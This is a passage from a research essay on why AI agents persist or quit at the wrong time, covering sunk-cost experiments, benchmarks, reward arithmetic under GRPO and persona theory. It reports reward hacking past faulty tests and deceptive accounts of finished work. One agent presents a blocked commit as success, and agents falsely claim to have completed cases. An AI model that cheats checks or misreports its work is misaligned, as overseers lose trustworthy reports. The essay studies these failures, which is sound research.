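Xiao and Yu also tested whether it mattered who had done the work. One prompt described the dead-end steps as the agent's own work, and another described them as a previous assistant's notes. They detected no difference in how often any of ten models switched, and for eight of them the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the work was described as the other assistant's, but this difference was not statistically significant.

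If agents have a motive like self-justification, the usual explanation for Staw's result, they should be slower to leave a dead end they believe they chose than one they believe someone else chose. But Staw's result does not rule out a dislike of waste as another motive, since many of Arkes and Blumer's students wanted to finish a radar-invisible plane that someone else's company had started.

The own-work test has an important weakness because Xiao and Yu replaced the tool calls with a one-line summary of each step, and reading that it did something may not affect a model the same way as actually doing it. They tried to address this by rigging the results of each agent's first five searches to lead it into a dead end. Many agents answered before making a search with unrigged results. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs reached such a search, and 24 of those switched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached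 one in 43 runs and switched in 79% of them. The runs that continued may have been unusual, so we can't infer from these rates how the rest would have behaved.

### Games with repeated choices

In the fishing game from *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, models made every choice themselves. Players filled nets with crabs, octopuses or fish. A net could hold only one kind of animal, so a player who switched to another kind lost the catch so far. The offers changed over time, sometimes abruptly, and switching was often worth the loss.

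People's average indifference point was 3.17, well above the ideal of zero. Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored fairly close to people, at 2.67 and 2.49, while GPT-5 was more persistent, at 4.55. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each, which was too few times for the researchers to calculate a score. Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, scored −1.68, which means it switched too soon.

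Similar scores don't always mean similar behaviour. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people did on average (34 versus 39), partly because it chose worse goals after switching. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on persistence, nets filled and choice of new goals, but the human data were public, so it may have learned from them directly. Centaur's score suggests that training on human choices doesn't guarantee human-like persistence. However, Centaur often gave invalid answers and needed several tries, so its score may partly reflect confusion.

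Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) used a simpler game in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. On each of 250 trials, a model chose between two planets and won or lost 100 coins. For a while, one planet gave a win 80% of the time and the other 20%. The odds then evened out or reversed, and the model had to infer the change from its wins and losses.

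After a loss, people switched planets about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 switched after 21% to 24% of losses, and DeepSeek-V3.2 after less than 4%. When the better planet changed, people kept choosing the previously better one for about 3 trials. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 did so for 7 to 11 trials, depending on how predictably the odds changed, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 20 to 27.

Some of this persistence was sensible. The better planet still loses 20% of the time, so one loss is weak evidence that the odds have changed. When the odds changed in a random order, Gemini 3 Flash won an average of 136 trials, compared with 137 for people in the comparison data. The figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 also overstate its error. The odds changed after 16 trials at the latest, so a streak of 27 choices must extend into later periods, when the old favourite may have been the better planet again. The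 models also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues fitted learning models to the choices and found that similar behaviour had different causes. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed its estimates after a loss. Gemini 3 Flash learned from losses, but it followed its current estimates so strictly that it rarely tried the other planet.

Several models were therefore more persistent than people in these games, but o4-mini was less persistent than people in the basic version of Staw's task. This may be because participants in Staw's task are told plainly that a division is declining, while players in the planet game have to recognise the change in a long list of wins and losses.

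### Agents also quit too soon

An agent with a general tendency to continue would usually fail by running out of time or turns. In some benchmarks, most failed runs end before that. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,050 tasks, many of them very long. The model failed 855, and in 746 of those it ended the run itself by submitting a final answer. On one task it submitted after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted an unsuccessful answer, it had typically left 18% of its allowance unused on the shortest tasks and 96% on the longest.

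*BABA-Bench* (2026), in which agents act as advocates for patients, had a similar result. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 ended because the agent declared that it had finished, and only 219 reached the 150-action limit. But models differed a lot. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the limit, while Inkling reached it in 54% of its runs.

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), by contrast, 79% of unresolved runs were still going when they reached the 90-minute limit. Some of those agents were making progress and might have finished with more time, so this isn't necessarily excess persistence.

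Training can make an agent that gives up too early persist for too long instead. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares versions of an agent trained on example runs with different maximum lengths. The version with the shortest limit gave up too early. The version with the longest limit was best at recovering from mistakes, but it kept working on tasks it had already solved. It often produced a working script, noticed a minor formatting problem and broke the script while trying to fix it. On one task, it succeeded in 3 of 8 attempts and took nearly twice as many steps as a version trained with half the limit, which succeeded in 5 of 8.

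In another experiment, an agent tended to quit sooner when it faced more errors. Researchers asked the coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B to add an automatic check to a small program, fix any errors the check found and commit the changes (record them in the project's history). They ran versions with 10, 51 and 258 errors 100 times each, and the model quit without committing in 58, 64 and 76 runs, respectively. Nearly all the runs that quit with 10 errors had tried some edits, while 71 of the 76 that quit with 258 errors had made none. The median quitting run lasted 56 steps with 10 errors and 17 with 258. The model read the error count but never worked out how long the repairs would take.

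Quitting may have been reasonable, because repairing 258 errors would have taken more than the 100 steps allowed. But in one run, instead of reporting failure, the model described the blocked commit as proof that its new check worked and treated the job as done.

When a short note in the prompt said that the model would get partial credit for each error it fixed, 41 of 100 runs on the largest version began real repairs. When the note said that grading was all or nothing, only 1 did. No partial-credit run finished, and the researchers never gave any reward. Describing incentives can therefore change persistence without further training. Both the shared-incentive account and the imitation account can explain this, because a model could have learned to respond to grading rules from its own rewards or from text about people.

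### Copying, obedience and unnoticed failure

Some persistence may come from the agent's own transcript rather than from rewards for finished results or human examples of persistence. A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, and repetition in that text makes more repetition likely. After several failed attempts, an agent's context contains several examples of the same action.

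*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a tool call right after reading that it failed. It discusses earlier evidence that a retry fails more often if the failed attempt is still in the context. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gave agents histories that contained repeated invalid actions, and some agents issued the same action again without mentioning the repetition. In *TIDE* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a loop rate of 32% in a simple grid game. Larger models tended to adapt better.

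This kind of copying differs from the imitation account because it doesn't require human text to contain examples of stubborn people. It could also explain why Xiao and Yu found no effect from who had done the work, since an agent that sees ten searches along one route has the same ten examples to copy, whoever made them.

Loops can have other causes, including memory. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied data-analysis agents whose software periodically shortened their history. Some agents repeated actions to recover results the software had dropped, and others checked results they still had. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more. Task length predicted loops much better than the agent's usual behaviour did. But lost memory can't explain every loop, because in *DeLoop* (2026) agents kept repeating actions even when their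 summaries were designed to record those actions.

Agents may also continue because someone told them to. Xiao and Yu's dead-end history ended with the instruction to "continue your investigation from where you left off". An obedient agent would resume the dead-end route. After a neutral history there was no route to resume, so the comparison doesn't separate obedience from attachment to past work. Their own-work test has the same problem, because both versions asked the agent to continue. The main runs of *ImpossibleBench* also fixed the number of turns, so an agent that followed the rules couldn't stop.

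Finally, an agent may continue because it doesn't realise that it is failing, so its estimate of p is too high. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether signs of uncertainty, such as an agent's stated confidence, predict failure in long research tasks. It measured this by AUROC, here the probability that a failed run shows more uncertainty than a successful one (0.5 is chance). Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no sign of uncertainty averaged more than 0.60 at the halfway point. Early confidence was a poor guide to the final result because the agents often changed their search direction along the way.

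An agent can also stop too soon because it doesn't notice that it has failed. In *BABA-Bench*, agents clearly claimed in 717 final summaries to have completed the case, but 233 of those summaries came from runs that had not reached every required outcome.

Researchers can distinguish a mistaken estimate from a sunk cost effect only if they know what chance of success the agent estimated when it decided to continue. Arkes and Blumer asked their students to estimate the plane's chance of success. Cheng and colleagues told models to judge feasibility, but they counted any response without a clear refusal as a judgment that the task was feasible. Their method would not distinguish a model that detected a missing tool and tried anyway from one that did not detect it.

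## How could outcome-only rewards teach an agent to keep going?

Those experiments tested finished models, so they can't show where the models' habits came from. We can judge whether rewards could teach an agent to persist by following a single step of reinforcement learning.

### One training update

Suppose an agent attempts a hard coding task eight times. In one attempt, it submits five fixes that fail and a sixth that passes the tests. In six others, it keeps trying until it runs out of turns. In the last, it stops early and truthfully reports that it is stuck. An outcome-only reward gives the successful attempt a 1 and the other seven a 0.

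*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents to search for evidence and answer questions, uses a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares the rollouts from the same task and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and every other rollout gets −0.38. Training then makes the steps of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

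The truthful report gets an advantage of −0.38, the same as each of the six rollouts that used up their turns. The update still favours continuing, because another rollout that continued got +2.65, which brings the total for the seven that continued to +0.38. The advantage also applies to the whole rollout, so the model becomes more likely to repeat everything that came before the successful fix, including five decisions to try again after a failure.

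If a share q of the rollouts in a group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1 − q)).

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure or truthful report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Reporting failure has the most negative advantage on easy tasks. This is reasonable because an agent that gives up on a task it usually solves should have continued. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that some developers score a failure as −1 instead of 0. This makes no difference after normalisation, as long as a truthful report of failure also scores −1.

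When all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes such groups as a waste of expensive rollouts. They are also a missed chance to teach the agent to stop. If the tests contradict each other, an agent that notices this in the first minute gets the same advantage as one that works until the last turn. Some versions of GRPO add a term that keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, but this term doesn't depend on whether stopping was right. Hard but solvable tasks therefore teach the model to continue, and it gets no correction from impossible ones.

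An impossible task can even reward persistence if the agent finds a way to cheat. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* gives two examples of how easily careful people produce tasks with faulty checks. The research group Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. OpenAI found that 18.8% of the tasks it audited in a coding benchmark had tests for features that the task description didn't mention. If one rollout in eight cheats its way past a faulty check, that rollout gets +2.65, while one that honestly reports the fault gets −0.38. OpenAI wrote in an August 2026 incident report that persistence is crucial for complex tasks but can amplify misalignment, and that training had sometimes rewarded out-of-bounds ways of completing a task.

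The choice of training tasks probably strengthens the effect. According to the essay, models learn most from tasks that they usually fail on the first try but solve within 64 tries, and AI companies try to buy such tasks. One success in a group of 64 gets an advantage of +7.9. Tasks that no rollout solves teach the model nothing, so developers have a reason to remove them. The model may then learn that nearly every task has a solution, which is true of its training tasks but not of users' tasks.

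Such a belief can keep an agent going much longer. In the earlier example, an agent that started out 90% confident that its task had a solution should have stopped after ten failures. If it starts out 99% confident and nothing else changes, it should stop after 17. This agent follows the stopping rule, but its estimate is too high, so someone watching might conclude that it ignores the chance of failure.

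### No user to report to

As the worked update shows, a truthful report can never have a positive advantage if the training environment has no user and the grader checks only the result. This is why the missing user matters in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*. Developers could add a simulated user and reward good reports, but the essay argues that this is hard to do consistently.

A software engineer who can't deliver what a product manager asked for could reasonably advise against the feature, deliver a slightly different version, ask for clarification, or explain that the request makes no sense. Many companies and contractors build training environments, and they may disagree about which of these responses to reward. Some may not have considered the question. A model that recognises who built an environment can learn which responses are rewarded there. If it can't tell, its safest choice is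 to keep working on the task.

Outcome-only rewards could teach an agent to keep going even if some environments reward reports. Suppose a stuck agent has a 10% chance of finishing if it continues. Suppose also that a fifth of environments reward a report, but only in the right form, which the agent guesses a third of the time. Reporting then earns a reward about 7% of the time, so continuing earns more reward on average.

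Rewarding a model for reporting failure on short impossible tasks might not be enough either. The model might at first report failure on long tasks too, but further training would remove this habit if such reports were never rewarded on long tasks.

The essay compares the problem to an older one in training from human ratings. Raters disagreed about what makes a good answer, so models may have learned to give vague answers that few raters disliked. Similarly, disagreement among simulated users could teach models to concentrate on the task and ignore the user.

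The essay calls these guesses "speculative and uncertain", but points out that some people say models constantly cheat on their tasks, while others never see it. This could be because their work resembles different training environments, or because some people write clearer prompts or check the results less carefully.

At least one developer has rewarded agents for reporting failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model on tasks it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. Some coding tasks lacked network access or were far too large, and in other tasks OpenAI disabled the tools or removed information that the model needed.

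GPT-5 gave deceptive responses in 17% of coding tests, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. When the browsing tools were broken, the rates were 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, where GPT-5 declined 53% and o3 declined 44%. The training may therefore have helped most on tasks similar to those it used, although the two models also differ in other ways. The deception tests measure whether a model misrepresents its work, which it can do after a long or short attempt.

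In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated much less often when it could flag a contradictory task for a human, as we would expect if it had learned to report failure when someone could receive the report. But o3 improved almost as much, and OpenAI doesn't describe any such training for o3. Both models may simply have followed an instruction that let them flag the task instead of cheating.

### What happens to refusals during training

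A more direct test of the effect of rewards is to measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Most such experiments ask the model questions that have no answer and count how often it says it doesn't know, which is a very simple form of reporting failure.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on competition mathematics. Every prompt included an instruction to say so if the model didn't know the answer, but the basic version of the training rewarded only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for instance by deleting a necessary number, and rewarded the model for refusing them. After this training, it refused 85% of the word problems.

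The experiments used a different algorithm from GRPO, so the loss of refusals doesn't depend on comparing rollouts within a group. Adding unanswerable problems to the training data restored refusals better in some models than in others. Making 1% of the problems unanswerable had little effect. At 10%, the smallest model, which specialised in mathematics, still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems, and it needed 30% before it refused most unanswerable questions. Adding these problems usually lowered accuracy on solvable ones by a few percentage points.

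The models trained to refuse also refused many more unanswerable factual questions, although the training covered only mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on these questions rose from 9% to 99%. But Shi and colleagues didn't test answerable factual questions, so the model might have learned to refuse factual questions in general.

*EchoSpec* (2026) found a similar loss in agents that use a search tool. Researchers removed the evidence needed to answer some questions and trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for correct answers only. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, it declined only 3% to 14% of them across three runs. *BAPO* (2026) also reports that search agents trained with reinforcement learning almost never admit that they don't know. But every model tested in *EchoSpec* declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more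 often when the evidence was missing than when it was present. Much of the original 47% may therefore have come from a general reluctance to answer, and losing that is partly an improvement.

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, used puzzles in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Ordinary training on correct answers reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals from 13.9% to 0.3%. Correct answers rose from 59.7% to 64.1% and wrong answers from 26.4% to 35.6%, so in net terms about two-thirds of the lost refusals became wrong answers. The effect didn't reliably carry over to Sudoku, which was not part of the training. The 8B model refused slightly more often there than before, and a 14B model refused less often.

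In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a small model for saying that a question had no answer, and rewarded it more if it also explained correctly what was missing. They first trained it on examples of good refusals, which raised its refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 51.9%. Training with the reward then raised the rate to 68.1%. When they left out the unanswerable training questions, the rate fell to 4.4%. This last figure may exaggerate the effect of an outcome-only reward, because their reward subtracted a point for refusing an answerable question but nothing for a wrong answer.

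The table compares refusal rates in three of these studies. In the last column, refusing also earned a better score than giving a wrong answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained without a reward for refusing | Trained with a reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, unanswerable word problems | 30% | 8% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, number puzzles | 13.9% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, number puzzles | 7.9% | 2.2% | 24.6% |
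| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, various unanswerable questions | 9.4% | 4.4% | 68.1% |

These are small models, but Liang and colleagues also compared two large ones. DeepSeek-R1 had much more reinforcement learning for reasoning than DeepSeek-V3, and it refused fewer unanswerable questions on all three of their test sets. On one set, R1 refused 9% and V3 refused 31%.

The results support the part of the shared-incentive account that says rewarding only correct answers can stop a model from truthfully reporting failure. They also show that models often had this problem before the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already tried to answer 70% of the unanswerable word problems, so the rewards strengthened an existing tendency.

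There is less evidence that the rewards made models work longer. A model can stop saying "I don't know" and guess immediately, without doing any more work. *EchoSpec* found that search agents stopped looking too soon when many pages repeated the same claim. They reached the primary evidence in 53% to 72% of runs when one page made the claim, but in only 20% to 31% when eight did. An agent that is too reluctant to admit failure can therefore still stop searching too soon.

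The number puzzles are a closer example of excess persistence. When Qwen3-32B answered puzzles it couldn't reliably solve, it wrote two to three times as much text as when it correctly refused. In one example from Guan and colleagues, a model wrote that its expression did not reach the target, gave another as its final answer, and then wrote that this one was wrong too. These models had not yet undergone the experimental training, so the observations don't show that rewarding correct answers made the attempts longer.

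Rewarding refusals too generously teaches a model to refuse questions it should answer. When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for refusing answerable questions, their model refused 36.2% of them, compared with 20.4% under the full penalty. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) suggests that a better reward can reduce this conflict between refusing and solving. The reward treats problems with no solution separately from problems too hard for the model, and adjusts the standard for hard problems as the model improves. Training this way made the model almost perfectly precise at detecting unsolvable problems and more accurate on solvable ones.

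### When extra work has a price

People and models don't share all of their incentives. Like a model trained with an outcome-only reward, a manager who will be promoted only if a product ships gains little by reporting failure. But the manager gives up evenings, other projects and perhaps a better job by continuing, while a model in training loses nothing unless the developer subtracts from its reward.

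If success is worth 1 to the manager and another attempt costs 0.05, the manager should stop once the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls below 5%, while a model rewarded only for the outcome should use every turn it has. Their incentives are most alike when the manager is spending someone else's money and putting in little personal effort.

If the number of turns is limited, turns used on a hopeless approach are no longer available for a better one, so training should teach the agent to change its approach in time. The agent still has no reason to stop before the limit. If outcome-only rewards are the main cause of persistence, we should expect agents to try many approaches but rarely report failure. Most of the search agents that Xiao and Yu tested left the dead-end route, which fits the first part of this prediction.

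An agent may also take unnecessary steps when they don't reduce its reward. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, found that rewarding only the final answer can favour long, redundant derivations even when a shorter one is equally correct.

Developers can penalize extra steps, but the effect depends on when the penalty applies. *SAAS* (2026) subtracts a small amount from the reward for each unnecessary search. It counts every search as unnecessary if the model can answer the question without searching, and otherwise counts only searches above a minimum. The penalty applies only when the final answer is fully correct, so it teaches an agent to succeed with fewer searches but does not penalize one that searches fifty times and then fails.

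Li and Shi penalise an agent for breaking rules about how it acts, even if it completes the task. One of their examples is an agent that repeatedly calls a person who doesn't respond. More calls can improve the chance of success, so an outcome-only reward encourages them. Agents trained with outcome-only rewards broke such rules in nearly every episode, while agents trained with penalties rarely broke them and still completed most tasks. Penalties can also teach the model something when every rollout fails, because rollouts with fewer violations get higher rewards.

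The same effect could make an agent stop too soon. Suppose each attempt reduces the reward by 0.01 and all eight rollouts fail, four after two attempts and four after ten. Their rewards are −0.02 and −0.10, so GRPO gives the short rollouts an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A penalty a tenth as large would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Now suppose that one of the four long rollouts succeeds. It gets +2.63, the other long rollouts get −0.52 each, and the short ones get −0.27 each. The long rollouts now total +1.07 and the short ones −1.07, which favours continuing. But in the group with no success, the short rollouts totalled +4, so that one group pushes the model towards stopping more strongly than three groups with one success each together push it towards continuing.

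If the model can tell which tasks are hopeless, it can learn to stop on those and continue on the others. If it can't, a tiny penalty may teach it to quit hard tasks in general. In versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, one group with a success would outweigh two without. The choice of version could therefore determine whether the agent learns to persist or to quit.

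Some users of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have described agents that stopped too soon and gave unconvincing reasons, sometimes after users told them to continue until they met a specific condition. This happened most often on large, difficult tasks and after a period without much progress. A length penalty during training could explain it, particularly if the training tasks were shorter than the users' tasks. Other users found that Opus 4.6 continued too readily, so the same model may have both problems in different settings.

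Early stopping has other possible causes. Agents may have learned to finish before they ran out of context, and a grader that checks only part of a task rewards an agent that does only that part. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guess which tests a grader will run, write a couple of easy ones and stop as soon as these pass. If the check is shallow, further work earns no reward and might break something that already passes. Fu says the cause is still unclear. Human text may also contribute, since stories and project reports usually end with a conclusion, which a model could imitate before finishing the work.

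Early stopping can help us compare the two accounts. Suppose developers trained two copies of the same base model on the same tasks, but deducted reward for each step from only one copy. The shared-incentive account would gain support if the penalized copy began to quit too early and the other persisted too long, even on new tasks with no penalty. Both copies would have learned from the same human text, so the text alone couldn't explain why they changed in opposite directions. A defender of the imitation account could reply that the penalty brought out a different character, such as a programmer who gives up easily, but the reward would still have determined which character the agent became.

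A strong penalty could suppress even a habit learned from human text, so to show that outcome-only rewards taught persistence, the copy trained without it would also have to become more persistent than the base model. Comparing released models gives much weaker evidence, because a new version usually differs in both pretraining data and rewards.

### Can rewards create behaviour or only amplify it?

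GRPO can only adjust the probability of behavior that already appears in the model's rollouts. A critic of the shared-incentive account can therefore argue that the tendency to persist must have come from somewhere else and that rewards only strengthened it.

Guan and colleagues found some support for this view when they tried to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse. They scored a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, so the model should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 50%. After training, it still refused only 0.5% of the puzzles, and raising the score for a refusal to 0.5 increased this to 0.6%. They explain that the model almost never refused during training, so it rarely received the reward for refusing.

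To solve this, the researchers rewrote failed attempts as refusals. They kept the reasoning, replaced the wrong answer with an admission of failure and a short summary, and added these examples to the training data. The model then refused 37.2% of the puzzles, and its accuracy was 61%, slightly higher than before training.

Their explanation may be incomplete. They report that the 8B model refused 13.9% of the puzzles before training. If refusals stayed at that rate and were spread evenly across the puzzles, about 70% of groups of eight would contain at least one. The model may have refused less often during training, or only on a few puzzles. But the 14B model started with fewer refusals and learned from the reward alone, so the rarity of refusals can't be the only reason the smaller model failed to learn.

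When Liang and colleagues skipped the training examples and used only rewards, refusals still rose from 9.4% to 65.1%. Correct explanations of what was missing rose only from 0.6% to 8.5%, whereas they reached 55.1% when the model had seen examples first. Rewards were much better at strengthening something the model already did fairly often than something it hardly ever did.

Persistence is easier to strengthen in this way because a long run of attempts consists of many small decisions to continue. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of trying again after each failure. It will make ten attempts on an impossible task only 0.2% of the time. If training on solvable tasks raises the chance of trying again to 95%, it will make ten attempts 63% of the time. Developers may never have seen the original model make ten attempts, even though training only made more common a response it already often had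 to failure.

Models can imitate people who give up as well as people who persist, so the objection also applies to stopping. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them a refusal, the untrained 3B model's refusal rate rose from 9.4% to 59.2%. The model could already refuse but rarely did without an example. Rewards can therefore determine which of the available responses becomes common, even if the first few attempts to continue came from patterns in human text.

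## How could human text teach an agent to keep going?

If rewards mainly strengthen what a model already does, its first decisions to try again after a failure must have another source. On the imitation account, that source is pretraining, because a model can't predict text about people at work without learning how people react to setbacks.

A forum post by a programmer who has tried three fixes for a crash might next describe a fourth fix, ask for help or say they are going back to the old version. To predict which, the model has to use whatever the post reveals about the writer's patience, skill and deadline. Fiction requires the same ability. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a story about a woman who wants an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job. In the finished story, he secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The model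 could hardly have written this without some representation of what each character wanted and knew.

This kind of prediction could make an agent persist even if most people in the text gave up easily. Suppose a fifth of the people in similar text are persistent and try again after 95% of their failures, while the others try again after half of theirs. With no other information about a person, a model should predict a 59% chance of another attempt. If the person has already tried again five times, the chance that they are persistent rises from 20% to 86%, and the predicted chance of another attempt rises to 89%. An agent that applies this prediction to its own transcript becomes less likely to stop the longer it goes on, although the next attempt is no more promising. Ott and colleagues described a similar effect in rats, where those still waiting after 15 seconds tend to be hungrier.

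Some evidence counts against this explanation. Earlier attempts reveal an agent's character only if the agent made them, so a prompt that attributes them to the agent should have a different effect from one that attributes them to a previous assistant. Xiao and Yu detected no such difference in ten models, although their prompts only summarised the earlier work.

### How later training selects a character

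The persona selection model, which three Anthropic researchers published in February 2026, describes how later training uses this stock of characters. Marks and colleagues predict that when training makes a model more likely to answer x with y, the Assistant, the character that answers users, will become more like the sort of character who would give that answer, including when it responds to other prompts.

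This would explain some odd results. Models trained on insecure code that users hadn't asked for have expressed a wish to harm people. A person who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect when the user's message asks for insecure code, presumably because the Assistant is only following instructions. Training another model to use archaic bird names led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as though it were still the 19th century.

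The same reasoning applies to persistence. Suppose training rewards a run in which five fixes fail and the sixth passes. Either a careful engineer who learns from each error message or a stubborn one who refuses to quit could produce that run. If the Assistant becomes more like the stubborn engineer, it should also persist too long in other kinds of work, where it wasn't rewarded for persisting. If the prompt had told the agent to use every attempt, the run would be weaker evidence of stubbornness, and the habit should spread less. Marks and colleagues don't report a test of either prediction.

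Some of their other evidence comes from traits that no developer would have wanted. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of dangerous AIs in science fiction.

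Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the Assistant is partly built from characters the model learned in pretraining. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that appears when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how much the model misbehaved after training on bad examples. In several other models, one direction in the internal activations separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. None of this work measured how long an agent tries before giving up.

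### Doubts about the theory

Marks and colleagues explain their doubts by comparing several views of how a model relates to its Assistant character. On one view, the model only simulates the Assistant and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the model has alien goals and plays the Assistant when doing so serves them.

They also discuss an intermediate possibility, in which training gives the model a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged might switch characters until it found one that held the user's attention, even if no character had that aim. Similarly, a reward based only on outcomes could train the mechanism to switch to a character with a new idea whenever the current one was about to give up. The agent would then persist even though none of its characters was stubborn, and searching its training text for stubborn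 people would not reveal the cause.

A model might also predict how a whole story will go. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt without planning to. In stories about inventors and explorers, the breakthrough often comes right after a series of failures. An agent that has failed five times could continue because its transcript resembles such a story, regardless of the Assistant's character.

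More reinforcement learning could make the theory less complete. Programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without examples of human play, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from human characters. Marks and colleagues think that language models usually reuse their characters because this is a simple way to satisfy the training objective. They expect this to change if training becomes extensive enough to teach entirely new behaviour. In their experience, the theory didn't become a worse guide during 2025, when this later training grew substantially, but they haven't measured this.

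### Does human writing favour persistence?

Even if the theory is right, human text has to contain enough misguided persistence for a model to learn it. This is plausible partly because people who succeed have more reason to write about their efforts than people who fail.

Suppose 1,000 people suffer a serious setback. Half of them stop and half carry on, and 10% of those who carry on succeed. If 60% of the successful people write about it but only 4% of everyone else does, there will be 48 stories by people who carried on, 30 of whom succeeded. A reader who takes these stories as typical will put the chance of success at 63%. The threshold in the report's first example of the stopping rule was 25%, so this reader would carry on, although the true chance is 10% and they should stop. A language model could learn the same mistaken estimate of p and then persist too long while following the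 stopping rule correctly.

Psychologists have found that people share failures less than successes. In *Hidden failures*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) ran a game with three boxes containing a loss of 1 cent, a gain of 20 cents and a gain of 80 cents. Players learned which boxes held the loss and the 20-cent gain, and could tell the next player about one of them. Revealing the loss was more helpful, because the next player would then win at least 20 cents, and 50 cents on average. Across several versions of this game and a similar one, participants were reluctant to share the failure. Teachers were also less likely to share what they had learned from failures than from successes.

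The same paper compares how often the words "success" and "failure" appear. A Google search gave 1.28 billion results for "success" and 553 million for "failure", and the New York Times had about 596,000 articles for "success" and 370,000 for "failure". These measures are crude because they count an article about heart failure under "failure" and one about a company's lack of success under "success".

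*The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) found that people underestimate how often things go wrong in more than 30 areas of life. The psychologists also searched about 2.4 million news articles and found that these underrepresented failures, according to *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026). Social media and online reviews had the same bias. When participants read headlines or reviews that left out failures, their estimates became less accurate. A model that learns from such text might also underestimate how often things go wrong, but the experiments tested only people.

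Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* describes seven studies in which people overestimated the chance that someone would succeed after first failing. If writers make the same mistake, their advice and stories probably make a second attempt sound more promising than it is.

Children's books seem to encourage persistence more directly. Researchers rated 28 of them for grit, and 19 scored at least four out of five, according to Queen's University's *Children's books nurture grit, determination, and hope*. But a character can show grit without persisting too long. In one of the books, a lemming outwits an owl that wants to eat it. The researchers see grit in the lemming, which keeps trying after its first trick fails, and also in the owl, which loses its meal and plans to improve its hunting. We would want an agent to give up on a lost cause and change its approach, as the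 owl does.

Human text also contains plenty of advice against persisting. Economics textbooks teach the sunk cost fallacy, investors tell each other to cut their losses, and business schools praise companies that end bad projects early. Programming forums contain many reports of failure, because programmers often post there when they are stuck. Published code may instead teach a model to persist, since it usually includes the fix that worked and leaves out the failed attempts.

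No published study seems to have measured how often pretraining data shows people persisting versus quitting. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, note that researchers have hardly studied the narrative content of this data. They scored about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open collection of more than 3 trillion tokens, on 12 features of narrative. These include conflict, changes in a character's condition and causal links between events, but not whether a character keeps trying or how the attempt ends.

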